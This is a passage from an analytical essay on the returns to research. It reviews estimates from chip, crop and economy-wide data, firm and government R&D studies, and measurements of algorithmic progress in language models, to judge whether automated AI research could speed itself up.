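| Firms, by sales per worker | three decades | −4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The table leaves out medicine because its output is measured in numbers of drugs or years of life, not as a percentage growth rate. According to Erdil and colleagues, the published article's beta for the whole economy is about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32.

Chips have by far the highest r, even though research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, because chip technology advanced much further. Chip density doubled more than twenty times, and each doubling reduced research productivity by only about 13%, compared with about 90% for a doubling of TFP.

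Part of the gap in r between chips and the economy also comes from the choice of units. If a chip's useful performance rose only with the square root of its transistor density, measuring A as performance instead of density would halve the growth rate of A, and so halve r to about 2.5. The condition r > 1 for self-sustaining acceleration applies only if doubling A doubles the amount of research AI can do. Transistor density has no such connection to research labour, so its r of 5 does not show that automated chip research would accelerate.

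### Why growth can stay steady

The growth rate of A is research productivity multiplied by research input. If research productivity falls by 5% a year and research input rises by 5% a year, the growth rate stays the same. In the United States, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research input must double over the same period to maintain the growth rate.

A beta above 0 explains this balance. If research input grows faster, A also grows faster, which makes further proportional progress harder. The steep fall in chip researchers' productivity thus partly results from the industry's rapid expansion. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms kept expanding because so many other industries wanted better chips.

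The industry studies also test the rival theory in which the number of products grows with the population, so research on each product stays constant. For chips and most of the crops, research on a single product rose severalfold without a matching rise in its growth rate, which contradicts that theory.

Research productivity could fall within each existing product while new products remain as easy to invent as before. Bloom and colleagues use the economy-wide series to address this possibility, because TFP should reflect new products as well as better versions of old ones. They acknowledge that if all the extra researchers worked on existing products and the number inventing new ones stayed constant, research on new products might not have become less productive. They consider this unlikely in an economy with a growing population.

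### If AI research had an r of 0.3

Suppose AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and the published values for the whole economy (lambda of 1 and beta of 3.1) applied to that research. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take 4.3 times as long as the one before (2^2.1). If the first took one year, the second would take more than four years and the third more than 18. Automation would cause a short burst of progress but no self-sustaining acceleration.

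There is good reason to doubt that AI algorithms have such a low r, however. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. If r were 0.32, research input would have had to grow about 19-fold a year to produce this improvement. Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues use far lower estimates of input growth, at 2.4-fold a year for laboratory staff and 3.3-fold for computing hardware.

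Slow adjustment towards balanced growth is unlikely to explain a gap this large. When input grows threefold a year, A approaches its balanced growth rate within about a year if lambda is 1 and about five years if lambda is 0.2. One measure of progress on an old model is not enough to establish r for AI, but it suggests that the economy-wide figure is too low for algorithms.

### Fitting the yearly data

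Average growth rates depend only on the first and last values of each series. Erdil and colleagues instead fitted the Jones equation to yearly US data from 1948 to 2014. They could not use ordinary linear regression because it requires A to rise every year in this case, and TFP fell between 1976 and 1983. Their model allows random fluctuations around the equation, and they chose the parameters that made the observed history most likely (maximum likelihood).

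To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the fit on 100 bootstrap samples, which imitate the variation that chance could have produced in the data.

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| lambda | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| beta | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| r | 0.245 | effectively infinite |
| r, if lambda is above 0 | 0.251 | 0.056 |

The third row has no useful standard error because r is a ratio, and a ratio can take almost any value when its denominator may be close to zero. In six of the 100 samples, lambda was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six samples, r is about 0.25, with a fairly narrow margin of error.

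This margin is much narrower than those for lambda and beta because research input and TFP rose together. According to the Jones equation, the logarithm of the growth rate depends on

lambda × log(I) − beta × log(A)

If log(A) had risen by exactly 0.27 for every rise of 1 in log(I), the growth rate would depend on (lambda − 0.27 × beta) × log(I). Growth was fairly steady while I rose nearly thirtyfold, so the term in brackets must be close to zero and r must be close to 0.27. But many pairs of lambda and beta have that ratio, and only the years when A and I departed from their shared trend help distinguish between them.

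There were few such departures, and the two series have a correlation of 0.974, which makes them nearly collinear. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of c reduces the effective sample for separating the two exponents by a factor of 1 / (1 − c²). That factor is about 20 here, so the 67 yearly observations are about as informative as 3 observations of uncorrelated series.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether research had any effect at all. Erdil and colleagues tested the hypothesis that lambda is 0, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on TFP growth. Allowing lambda to differ from 0 improved the fit, but if research had no effect, random variation would produce an improvement at least that large about 13% of the time (p = 0.13). They therefore could not reject the hypothesis at the usual 5% level.

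With so little independent variation, the test would probably miss even a large effect, so this result is not evidence that research is useless. But the narrow margin around 0.25 depends on the assumption that research drives TFP. That assumption needs other evidence, because any two quantities that grow steadily over the same decades have a stable ratio of growth rates, even if neither affects the other.

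### Percentage gains and absolute gains

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) wrote the best-known critique of the historical estimates, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They argue that the measured trend in research productivity depends on how an idea is defined. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises transistor density by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors.

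They also accuse Bloom and colleagues of switching between definitions. The medical studies count absolute years of life because life expectancy has risen in a straight line, but the crop studies count percentage gains even though crop yields have also risen in a straight line. A chapter in an OECD book gives an example in which constant research effort adds the same amount to crop yields every year, while their growth rate falls from 1.5% to 1.0%. Whether research has become less productive depends on which figure one considers important.

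In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and his co-authors agree that ideas have no natural unit. They focus on percentage growth because living standards have grown exponentially for more than a century. They argue that if a rapidly growing research effort produces only straight-line progress, that strengthens their case.

The disagreement depends on the size of beta, because a given team's absolute gains shrink only if beta is above 1. For chips, beta is 0.2, so researchers achieved smaller percentage gains but much larger absolute ones. For the whole economy, beta is about 3, and both kinds of gain shrank. Guzey and colleagues themselves point out that American TFP has risen in roughly a straight line since 1950. Research input has multiplied many times since then, so the absolute gain per researcher must have fallen sharply. The economy-wide result therefore holds under either definition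 of an idea.

Forecasters of AI progress need to know whether proportional gains in A outpace the rising difficulty of research. As long as A is in the right units, r measures this directly, so they don't have to settle what counts as an idea.

### Which research counts

Guzey and colleagues also try to show that the chip result could disappear under different assumptions about research input. They start from the 8-fold increase in input that Bloom and colleagues obtained by counting only semiconductor research. They then suppose that half of the semiconductor research in 2014 concerned other products, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a 4-fold increase. If talented engineers had also moved into software, so that the average chip researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, the increase would vanish. If large, ageing firms had also made research twice as difficult, input would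 have fallen to half its starting level.

These assumptions are illustrative, and Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. Bloom and his co-authors make the same point in their reply, asking whether anyone believes that chip research needed no more people of the same quality in 2005 than in 1975.

But the estimate of r is less robust than the general finding that research became harder. For chips, r is about 5 if research input grew 18-fold, about 7 if it grew 8-fold, and about 11 if it grew 4-fold. A critic can therefore accept that ideas are getting harder to find and still estimate an r twice as large.

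For many technologies, nobody can say which research to count. Erdil and colleagues recount that Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but could not build a research series that covered electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The published cases may therefore be unrepresentative, because a field with decades of consistent research statistics is likely to be an established one, where the easiest discoveries may already have been made.

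### The quality of researchers

If the extra researchers were less able than their predecessors, research input grew more slowly than measured, and r is higher than it appears. Dividing spending by wages corrects for this only if pay reflects ability, which Guzey and colleagues doubt. Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate.

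According to Erdil and colleagues, Ekerdt and Wu (2023) make the related argument that the wage adjustment may fail because the marginal researcher, the one a laboratory adds when it expands, can be less productive than the average researcher.

If the average graduate becomes less able as more people attend college, average graduate pay will rise more slowly than the pay of a graduate of constant ability. A wage series based on the average would then exaggerate the growth in research input. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with output per person in place of graduate pay and obtained similar results.

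If researchers' average ability fell by 1% a year from 1948 to 2014, true research input grew by 4.15% a year instead of 5.15%, and r rises from 0.27 to 0.34. For r to reach 1, average ability would have to have fallen by 3.7% a year, leaving the researchers of 2014 about a twelfth as able as those of 1948. Falling ability may well have lowered the estimate of r, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 0.27 and 1.

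Smaller corrections could still matter for AI. A country that expands its research workforce may run out of highly talented people, whereas a laboratory can run more copies of its best model without loss of quality. If a decline in average talent lowered the historical r, that part of the diminishing returns would not apply to AI researchers.

### Ideas from other fields

Chip makers also benefit from research outside their own budgets, such as advances in materials science. Bloom and colleagues argue that these spillovers do not undermine their finding of declining research productivity, because outside research makes chip research look more productive than it is. They acknowledge that the decline could be misleading if spillovers were larger in the 1970s than later, but know of no evidence for this.

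Spillovers are a bigger problem for estimates of r. If help from outside the field grew over time, chip researchers get credit for progress that others made possible, and the estimate of r is too high. This applies especially to narrow fields. If a forecaster applies an r estimated from one industry to a laboratory whose researchers speed up while the rest of science does not, the forecast will be too optimistic.

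Erdil and colleagues extend the point to equipment, such as the growing amount of computing power that programmers use for experiments.

### Doubts about TFP

TFP reflects every influence on output besides capital and labour, not only technology. According to Guzey and colleagues, American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. In those years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italian TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although output per person had doubled. Guzey and colleagues conclude that TFP should never be used to measure innovation.

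They also argue that TFP leaves out much of the value of new technology. For example, Wikipedia gave readers far more information than the encyclopedias it replaced, but it removed encyclopedia sales from the national accounts.

TFP estimates also depend on how economists measure education, the shares of income going to labour and capital, and output. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of China's TFP growth after 1978, one of 3.6% a year and the other close to zero. The American figures are less controversial, but some of the measured growth may come from moving workers and capital to better uses. Removing that part would lower r, and adding the value of free services would raise it.

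Recessions distort long averages less, so the 1973–82 decline does less damage to a 66-year estimate. Missing output could bias even a long average, but only an enormous error would change the conclusion by itself. For r to reach 1, technology would have had to improve about thirtyfold between 1948 and 2014 instead of 2.5-fold. Free internet services cannot explain most of that gap, since they did not exist for most of the period.

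Several errors together could have a larger effect. If technology actually grew twice as fast as TFP and researchers' ability fell by 1% a year, r would be about 0.68. That is still below 1, but it is more than twice the original estimate and far outside the statistical margin of 0.056. Uncertainty about what to measure is therefore much larger than the uncertainty from fitting the equation.

### Gradual growth and sudden jumps

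Research input in the American series grows gradually, at 5.15% a year. At that rate it takes almost 90 years to rise a hundredfold, while automation might bring such an increase to AI research in a few years or less.

The estimates from Erdil and colleagues are far more informative about the eventual effect of such a jump than about its immediate effect. If the equation holds and research input later resumes its old growth rate, a hundredfold jump eventually raises A to 100^r times its level without the jump, or about 2.5 to 4 times within one standard error of the estimate. The growth rate immediately after the jump rises by a factor of 100^lambda, or about 10 to 20,000 within one standard error.

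Even a precise estimate of lambda from this history might not apply to a sudden expansion of research. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and shortages of talent to be worse when a country doubles its research in a single year than when it does so gradually. Copies of an AI model would avoid the shortage of talent, but they might duplicate one another's work more than people do.

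## Firm, patent and country studies of research spending

The American series records a single history in which research and technology rose together. Studies can instead compare many firms, countries and government agencies, some of which changed their research spending for reasons that had little to do with economic growth. Economists have used these differences for more than half a century to estimate the returns to research, but they usually use "returns" to mean something other than r.

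### The rate of return and r

The rate of return on research is the extra yearly output from an extra dollar of research spending. To estimate it, economists usually treat past research as capital. They add up a firm's research spending over the years, subtract an allowance for knowledge that has lost its value, and call the result the research stock, K. They then estimate the elasticity of output, Y, with respect to this stock.

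In a survey of this work, Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, give the formula that connects the two:

rate of return = elasticity × (Y / K)

Suppose a firm produces $100 million a year and has a research stock of $30 million, or 30% of its output. With an elasticity of 0.08, adding 1% to the stock costs $300,000 and raises yearly output by $80,000. The rate of return is 0.08 / 0.3, or about 27%.

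Unlike r, the rate of return depends on what research costs. If researchers and their equipment became twice as expensive, each dollar would buy half as much research and the rate of return would halve. The exponents lambda and beta would stay the same, and so would r.

The rate of return can therefore be high even when r is well below 1. If an economy spends 3% of its output on research, and this research raises TFP by 1.5% a year, each dollar of research adds an average of 50 cents to yearly output, a return of 50%. If lambda is 1, an extra dollar initially adds as much as the average one.

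If r is 0.27, so that beta is about 3.7, the extra ideas make later ones harder to find, and the economy gradually falls back towards the path it would have followed without them. The gain as a share of output halves about every 12 years. An investment that initially returns 50% a year and fades this slowly is excellent, but an r of 0.27 is far too low for automated research to speed itself up.

Firms' own decisions also weaken the connection between measured returns and r. As Hall and colleagues point out, a firm chooses how much to invest based on the return it expects, which should end up roughly equal to its cost of capital. A field full of promising ideas attracts more spending until the last dollar earns about what it would earn elsewhere. The measured return may then be ordinary even if r is very high.

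The elasticity is more closely related to r. If lambda is 1 and knowledge never loses its value, the Jones equation implies that A eventually rises in proportion to accumulated research input to the power r. The elasticity of TFP to a whole economy's research stock would then be an estimate of r. A single firm's elasticity covers only the benefit that the firm keeps.

### What firms earn from their own research

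The firm-level elasticities that Hall and colleagues collected range from 0.01 to 0.25 and centre on about 0.08. They conclude that rates of return in rich countries have been strongly positive, most likely between 20% and 30%, although some estimates reach 75%.

The higher elasticities generally come from comparing different firms. When economists follow the same firms over time, the estimates are lower and often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparisons between firms may attribute to research the effects of other advantages, such as good management or a promising industry. Following each firm over time removes the effects of its permanent advantages, but the remaining changes in the research stock are small, so measurement errors matter more. Research also tends to grow alongside physical capital and general technical progress, so the panel studies have part of the same collinearity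 problem as the national series.

Many studies estimate the rate of return directly from the ratio of research spending to output and assume that knowledge never loses its value, which understates the gross return. If a firm's research spending grows by 10% a year but its stock of knowledge depreciates by 15% a year, only two-fifths of the spending adds to the stock, and the true gross return is 2.5 times the estimate.

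The net return to R&D depends on how fast its value depreciates, and nobody knows the right rate. In *Measuring the Returns to R&D: The Depreciation Problem*, Hall (2005) estimated the rate for American manufacturing firms between 1974 and 2003. It was near zero when estimated from production data, but between 20% and 40% a year when estimated from stock-market values. Depending on which rate is used, a gross return of 27% could therefore mean a net return of about 27% or a loss of as much as 13%.

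Part of this loss is private. When a competitor copies a better manufacturing process, the inventor's profits fall, but the process works as well as before. A forecaster who applied a firm's depreciation rate to a whole field's stock of ideas would overestimate how quickly those ideas lose their value.

Hall and colleagues warn against treating the return to research as a "scientific constant", because it depends on competitors' strategies and on economic conditions that firms cannot foresee. An average across decades of firm studies helps show whether research pays, but it gives little reason to expect the same return from a new kind of research.

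### Spillovers and lost sales

Other firms may learn from a firm's research or lose customers to its new products. The social return counts the benefits to everyone in the economy, so it excludes sales that a firm merely takes from a rival, which are part of the firm's private return.

To estimate spillovers, economists usually add up the research stocks of other firms, giving more weight to closer firms. They might measure closeness by how much two firms' patents fall in the same fields, or by how much the firms buy from each other. But firms that use the same technology often sell competing products, so one firm's research can both help and harm another, and the two effects can cancel out in the data.

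Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the effects by measuring how close firms were in technology and, separately, in product markets. If two firms work on similar batteries but one sells cars and the other sells power tools, each can learn from the other without competing for customers. Hall and colleagues report that the harmful effect appeared among firms close in product markets, as one would expect if research takes business from rivals.

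In the version of their paper published in 2013, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for reasons other than a firm's recent discoveries. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) reports that they estimated the gross social return on private research at 55%, about twice the private returns that Hall and colleagues consider most likely.

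Earlier case studies found a similar gap. In 1977, Edwin Mansfield and colleagues calculated the costs and benefits of 17 industrial innovations and found a median social return of 56% and a median private return of 25%. They adjusted for failed research, but Hall and colleagues caution that case studies tend to select successful innovations.

A calculation for the whole economy avoids that selection. Jones and Summers (2022) used aggregate postwar American data in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, and Fieldhouse and Mertens report its gross social return as 67%. The figure covers private and public research together. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, objects that an average of this kind cannot show whether government research has a higher or lower return than other research.

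Direct estimates of spillovers vary much more than the figures of 55%, 56% and 67%. In the studies that Hall and colleagues survey, the return to outside research ranges from close to zero to 100% or more, depending on the industry and on how economists measure closeness. In 1995, David Coe and Elhanan Helpman weighted foreign research by each country's imports and found large spillovers between trading partners. Wolfgang Keller later found significant spillovers using random weights, which casts doubt on trade as the explanation.

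*What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?*, a meta-analysis of spillover estimates, found a smaller average effect than most earlier reviews had reported. Among studies with enough data to detect an effect reliably, the average was too small to matter in practice. After adjusting for differences in method, however, the effect was large among OECD firms, industries and countries. There is therefore fairly good evidence that some spillovers exist in rich economies, but their size is uncertain.

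These studies also provide a rough check on r. In the survey by Hall and colleagues, most estimates of the elasticity of output to outside research lie between 0.05 and 0.09. Adding the typical 0.08 for a firm's own research suggests that if every firm increased its research stock by 1%, output would rise by 0.13% to 0.17%. This is roughly half the American r of about 0.3.

The comparison is rough. In the firm studies, any knowledge that reaches all firms at once is often absorbed into a general time trend, which makes the total too low, while business stealing makes it too high. But nothing in the firm studies suggests that the economy-wide estimate of r is several times too small.

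### Changes in government budgets

Firms spend more on research when they see good opportunities, and those opportunities would have raised productivity somewhat even without the extra spending. Studies of government budgets can avoid this problem when politicians change the budgets for unrelated reasons, such as competition with the Soviet Union.

Fieldhouse and Mertens collected the research budgets that Congress approved for five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019. They identified 257 large changes and read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each happened. They excluded 46 that responded to short-run economic conditions, such as the extra medical research funding in the 2009 stimulus. Congress made the remaining changes for reasons such as putting a man on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

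They then followed the economy for 15 years after each unexpected change, controlling for earlier productivity, research and stock-market returns. After an increase in non-defence budgets, the government's research stock took 8 to 10 years to peak. TFP did not change significantly for several years, but by the end of the 15 years it was about 0.2% higher for each 1% rise in the total government research stock.

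Some of that gain came from roads, schools and other public infrastructure, which also expanded. After removing the estimated contribution of this infrastructure, Fieldhouse and Mertens find an elasticity of 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.15. Since the government's research stock averages only about 6% of GDP, this elasticity implies a gross return of about 180% (0.11 / 0.06). Their estimates range from 140% to 210%. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave 150% to 300%.

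The result addresses a weakness of the national series, from which Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research had no effect on TFP, because here research increased first, for mostly political reasons, and TFP followed. But much of the evidence comes from the space race, and the effect is only marginally significant when Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out the late 1950s and early 1960s. The elasticity also depends on the assumed depreciation rate. It is 0.18 if knowledge never depreciates and 0.09 if it depreciates twice as fast as official statistics assume.

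The estimates for defence research are too imprecise to show whether the effect is positive. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite a 2025 study by Enrico Moretti and colleagues that used differences between OECD countries and found positive effects on private research and productivity.

Most of the older studies surveyed by Hall and colleagues found lower returns to public research than to private research. Those studies focused on manufacturing, while much public research benefits services such as health care, whose output is hard to measure. Fieldhouse and Mertens note that 34 cents of each federal non-defence research dollar goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each private dollar. Basic research is more likely to help people outside the organisation that does it.

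A more recent study by Arnaud Dyèvre (2024) supports the high estimate using a different source of variation. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, he matched firms to patents and used differences in the firms' exposure to changes in federal funding. He also used differences in leniency between patent examiners, which affect an invention's chance of receiving a patent regardless of its merit. He found that government research has spillovers two to three times as large as those of private research.

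Even so, a return of 180% is compatible with a low r. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute about a fifth of postwar TFP growth to non-defence government research. The growth-ratio estimate of r assumes that research caused all TFP growth. If causal evidence showed that research as a whole caused only half of it, an estimate of 0.27 would fall to about 0.14.

### Duplication and the stock of ideas

None of these studies separates lambda from beta. Other economists have tried to separate them by comparing the output of new knowledge, usually patents, across countries, regions and industries. These differ in how many researchers they have and how much knowledge they start with, so the two need not rise together as they do in a single country's history.

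Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira combined the results in two meta-analyses, one for each exponent. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2018 working paper; journal version 2020) measures how strongly new knowledge responds to research resources, which corresponds to lambda. The average estimate is only about 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. If journals prefer clearly positive effects, the true average may be lower still.

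A lambda of 0.2 implies severe duplication, as the next table shows. The table assumes that research requires only researchers, and includes the 0.75 that Bloom and colleagues tried as an alternative to 1. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) chose the value of 0.4 for research labour in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* after surveying existing estimates.

| lambda | Immediate rise in progress from 1,000 times as many researchers | Increase in researchers needed for 10 times the progress |
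|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 178 times | 22 times |
| 0.4 | 16 times | 316 times |
| 0.2 | 4 times | 100,000 times |

If an elasticity of 0.2 applied to AI, a laboratory that replaced each researcher with a thousand equally able AI systems would at first progress only four times as fast.

The 0.2 figure may be too low. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that counted research workers, and lower ones in studies that used population as a proxy for research resources. Measuring research poorly makes progress appear less responsive to research than it is. Values were also higher in studies that used instrumental variables, which can correct for this error by using only the changes in research that come from a known outside source.

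The second meta-analysis, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018), examines the effect of existing knowledge on new knowledge. This effect is the exponent phi, equal to 1 − beta. The average estimate of phi was slightly below 1, so beta is slightly above 0. An earlier version, *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), reported a confidence interval for phi that extended above 1, which allowed for a negative beta.

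Because beta is so close to zero, small differences in phi have large effects on r. If lambda is 0.2, r is 1 when phi is 0.8, 2 when phi is 0.9, and 4 when phi is 0.95. Besiroglu and colleagues chose a middle value of 0.5 for phi, which gives an r of 0.8 with their lambda of 0.4. The meta-analyses therefore don't determine whether r is above or below 1.

The patent estimates also seem to contradict the American series, in which beta is about 3 and phi about −2. Much of the conflict may come from using patents to measure ideas. If TFP is proportional to the fourth root of the patent stock, so that doubling the stock raises TFP by only 19%, then a beta of 0.1 for patents becomes 0.4 for TFP, and an r of 2 becomes 0.5. Lambda stays the same, because it measures how the growth rate responds to research, whatever the units of A.

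Comparing countries can also push estimates of phi towards 1, because a large country, or one where patents are easy to obtain, will have many old patents and many new ones even if its inventors learn nothing from the past. Consistent with this, Neves and Sequeira found a weaker effect of existing knowledge when studies measured it by something other than the patent stock.

Changes in patent law cause similar problems over time. If a country makes software patentable, its patent count may jump without any new research. Erdil and colleagues point out that some studies use patents to measure research input, and that legal changes would then make lambda look too low. The estimate of lambda is the more useful of the two exponents for AI, because it at least doesn't depend on the value of a patent.

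### Small changes in human research and large changes in AI research

The firm and budget studies measure the effect of small changes. A tax credit might raise a firm's research by a few per cent, and the firm can hire assistants and buy equipment in the usual proportions. Even an accurate elasticity from these studies is therefore weak evidence about the effect of automation, which could multiply the number of researchers many times over while computing power grew much more slowly.

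Some duplication of research comes from patent races between firms, whereas managers in a single AI laboratory can give each group a different problem. A lambda estimated across firms or countries may therefore be too low for AI researchers in one laboratory. It would still be relevant if several laboratories pursued the same ideas in secret.

Lambda describes the effect of adding researchers, not of speeding them up. If lambda is 0.2, ten times as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast. If the same researchers and all their experiments ran ten times as fast, ten years of progress would take one year whatever the value of lambda. AI systems may well work faster than people, but their experiments will speed up as much only if computing does too.

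Spillovers complicate forecasts for a single company. In the studies that Hall and colleagues survey, outside research contributes about as much to a firm's output as its own does. If this were also true in AI, a laboratory that automated its research while its competitors did not would gain only about half as much as it would if research increased equally across the field. Its discoveries would also spread to competitors through publications, departing staff and imitation. The private return would therefore understate the effect on AI progress as a whole, while the social return would overstate the lead the laboratory could gain.

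## Training records, algorithmic progress and the trade-off between compute and data

Studies of human research can only suggest what r might be for AI. A direct estimate requires the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Outsiders infer that rate from published records of how developers trained their models and how well the models performed.

### Progress as a residual

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured algorithmic progress as a residual, much as economists measure TFP, using about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their inputs were each model's number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or parts of words. The output was the model's loss on standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. Loss measures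 how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

They started from a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, had fitted to experiments with more than 400 models:

loss = floor + u / N^p + v / D^q

The floor is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on unlimited data would still have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow. Papers in this field usually write the exponents p and q as alpha and beta, but that beta is unrelated to the beta in the Jones equation.

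Ho and colleagues then assume that each parameter and each token becomes more effective by a constant percentage every year. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the growth rates of parameter and token effectiveness add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. In their preferred version of the model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, which later papers usually round to threefold.

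This residual has the same weakness as TFP because it includes everything that lowers loss apart from the measured inputs. If developers switched to better training text, the method would count the gain as algorithmic progress. Better algorithms and larger training runs also arrived together, and this collinearity makes their effects hard to separate.

The method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how the estimate is biased if developers with the best algorithms tend to train on less data, perhaps because they need less. Their models will perform well despite having little data, so the fit will underestimate how much data helps. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by the effect of data, so it will be too high.

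In the historical fit, the exponent on data is only about 0.04, well below the values from experiments that keep algorithms fixed. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the method overstates progress about ninefold. Correcting for this would reduce an annual growth factor of 3 to about 1.13, or 13% a year.

### Fixing a level of performance

The alternative is to choose a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it, as Cunningham and colleagues did with GPT-2. This approach doesn't need a formula for loss, but the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the chosen level. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied it to systems that classify photographs. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, which is about a threefold improvement a year. The compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67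 months, which is about a 250,000-fold improvement a year.

Only the newest systems reach a demanding level of performance, so the trend for that level rests on a few systems over a short period. The same problem arises with language models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed about equally well, but Grok 4 used roughly five times as much training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, every year.

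An easier level gives a steadier trend, but one that may reveal little about the largest models.

### From threefold to tenfold a year

Later studies measured performance by scores on benchmarks (tests of knowledge and reasoning) rather than by loss. Each benchmark is useful for only a few years, until the best models approach a perfect score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Its statistical model assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and an AI model scores about 50% when the two are equal. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they test, early models can be compared with recent ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method.

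*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizon to measure performance. Anson Ho's 2026 Epoch AI article, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects these estimates and adds his own best guess for all stages of training. The ranges in the table come from Ho's article.

| Source | Scope | Yearly improvement | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
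| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, measured by loss | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3 times | 2 to 40 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Mostly pretraining, measured by benchmarks | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct comparison of models | Mostly pretraining, measured by benchmarks | 10 times | 2 to 400 times |
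| Epoch AI (2026) | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 times (80% interval) |

The first range is wider than the original confidence interval because it uses updated data. Cunningham and colleagues report Whitfill and colleagues' estimate as 3.5 instead of 3 and describe it as covering all of training.

The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a trained model to follow instructions or solve problems. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain on some science and mathematics tests equal to that from about 10 times as much pretraining compute. Such a gain raises the growth rate in the year it arrives but may not recur.

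The choice of benchmarks also affects estimates of progress. Developers know which tests customers and journalists look at, and can train for them. If models improve faster on these tests than on other work, estimates based on the tests will be too high.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is another problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so this appears as a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't by itself produce a model better than the larger one, so forecasts of the most capable systems should give it less weight.

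Most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use, especially in post-training, which makes these problems worse. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says that his tenfold figure might change from one day to the next. As a check, he compares two OpenAI models that used about the same training compute. The small gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better on a test of general knowledge than the large GPT-3, released in 2020, which suggests an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

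Using tenfold rather than threefold growth would roughly double any r calculated from the growth rate. Ho himself finds tenfold growth hard to reconcile with what developers changed. It would imply that DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, is a million times as efficient, although the two models have fairly similar designs.

### Taking the improvements out again

Experiments can show where the gains came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced components of a small modern language model of 3.6 million parameters with older ones, a procedure called ablation, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

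Most components made little difference. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters during training improved efficiency by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of representing word order by 1.44, and rescaling the signals inside the network at an earlier point by 1.87. Using different schedules for reducing the size of the adjustments during training changed efficiency by less than 5%.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results for four of the newer components suggested a combined saving of 3.55 times, but reverting all four at once showed a saving of only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run even worse than it did in a Model T. Testing each part separately therefore exaggerates their combined contribution.

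They also compared the modern model, a Transformer, with its predecessor, the LSTM, which was the leading type of language model before 2017. At the small scale of the ablations, the full change from LSTM to modern Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for innovations they could not test, including better data, brought the total gain to less than 100-fold. Extrapolating the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues gives a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly the same period.

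### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of this gap by showing that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. They trained both types of model at a range of sizes and found that

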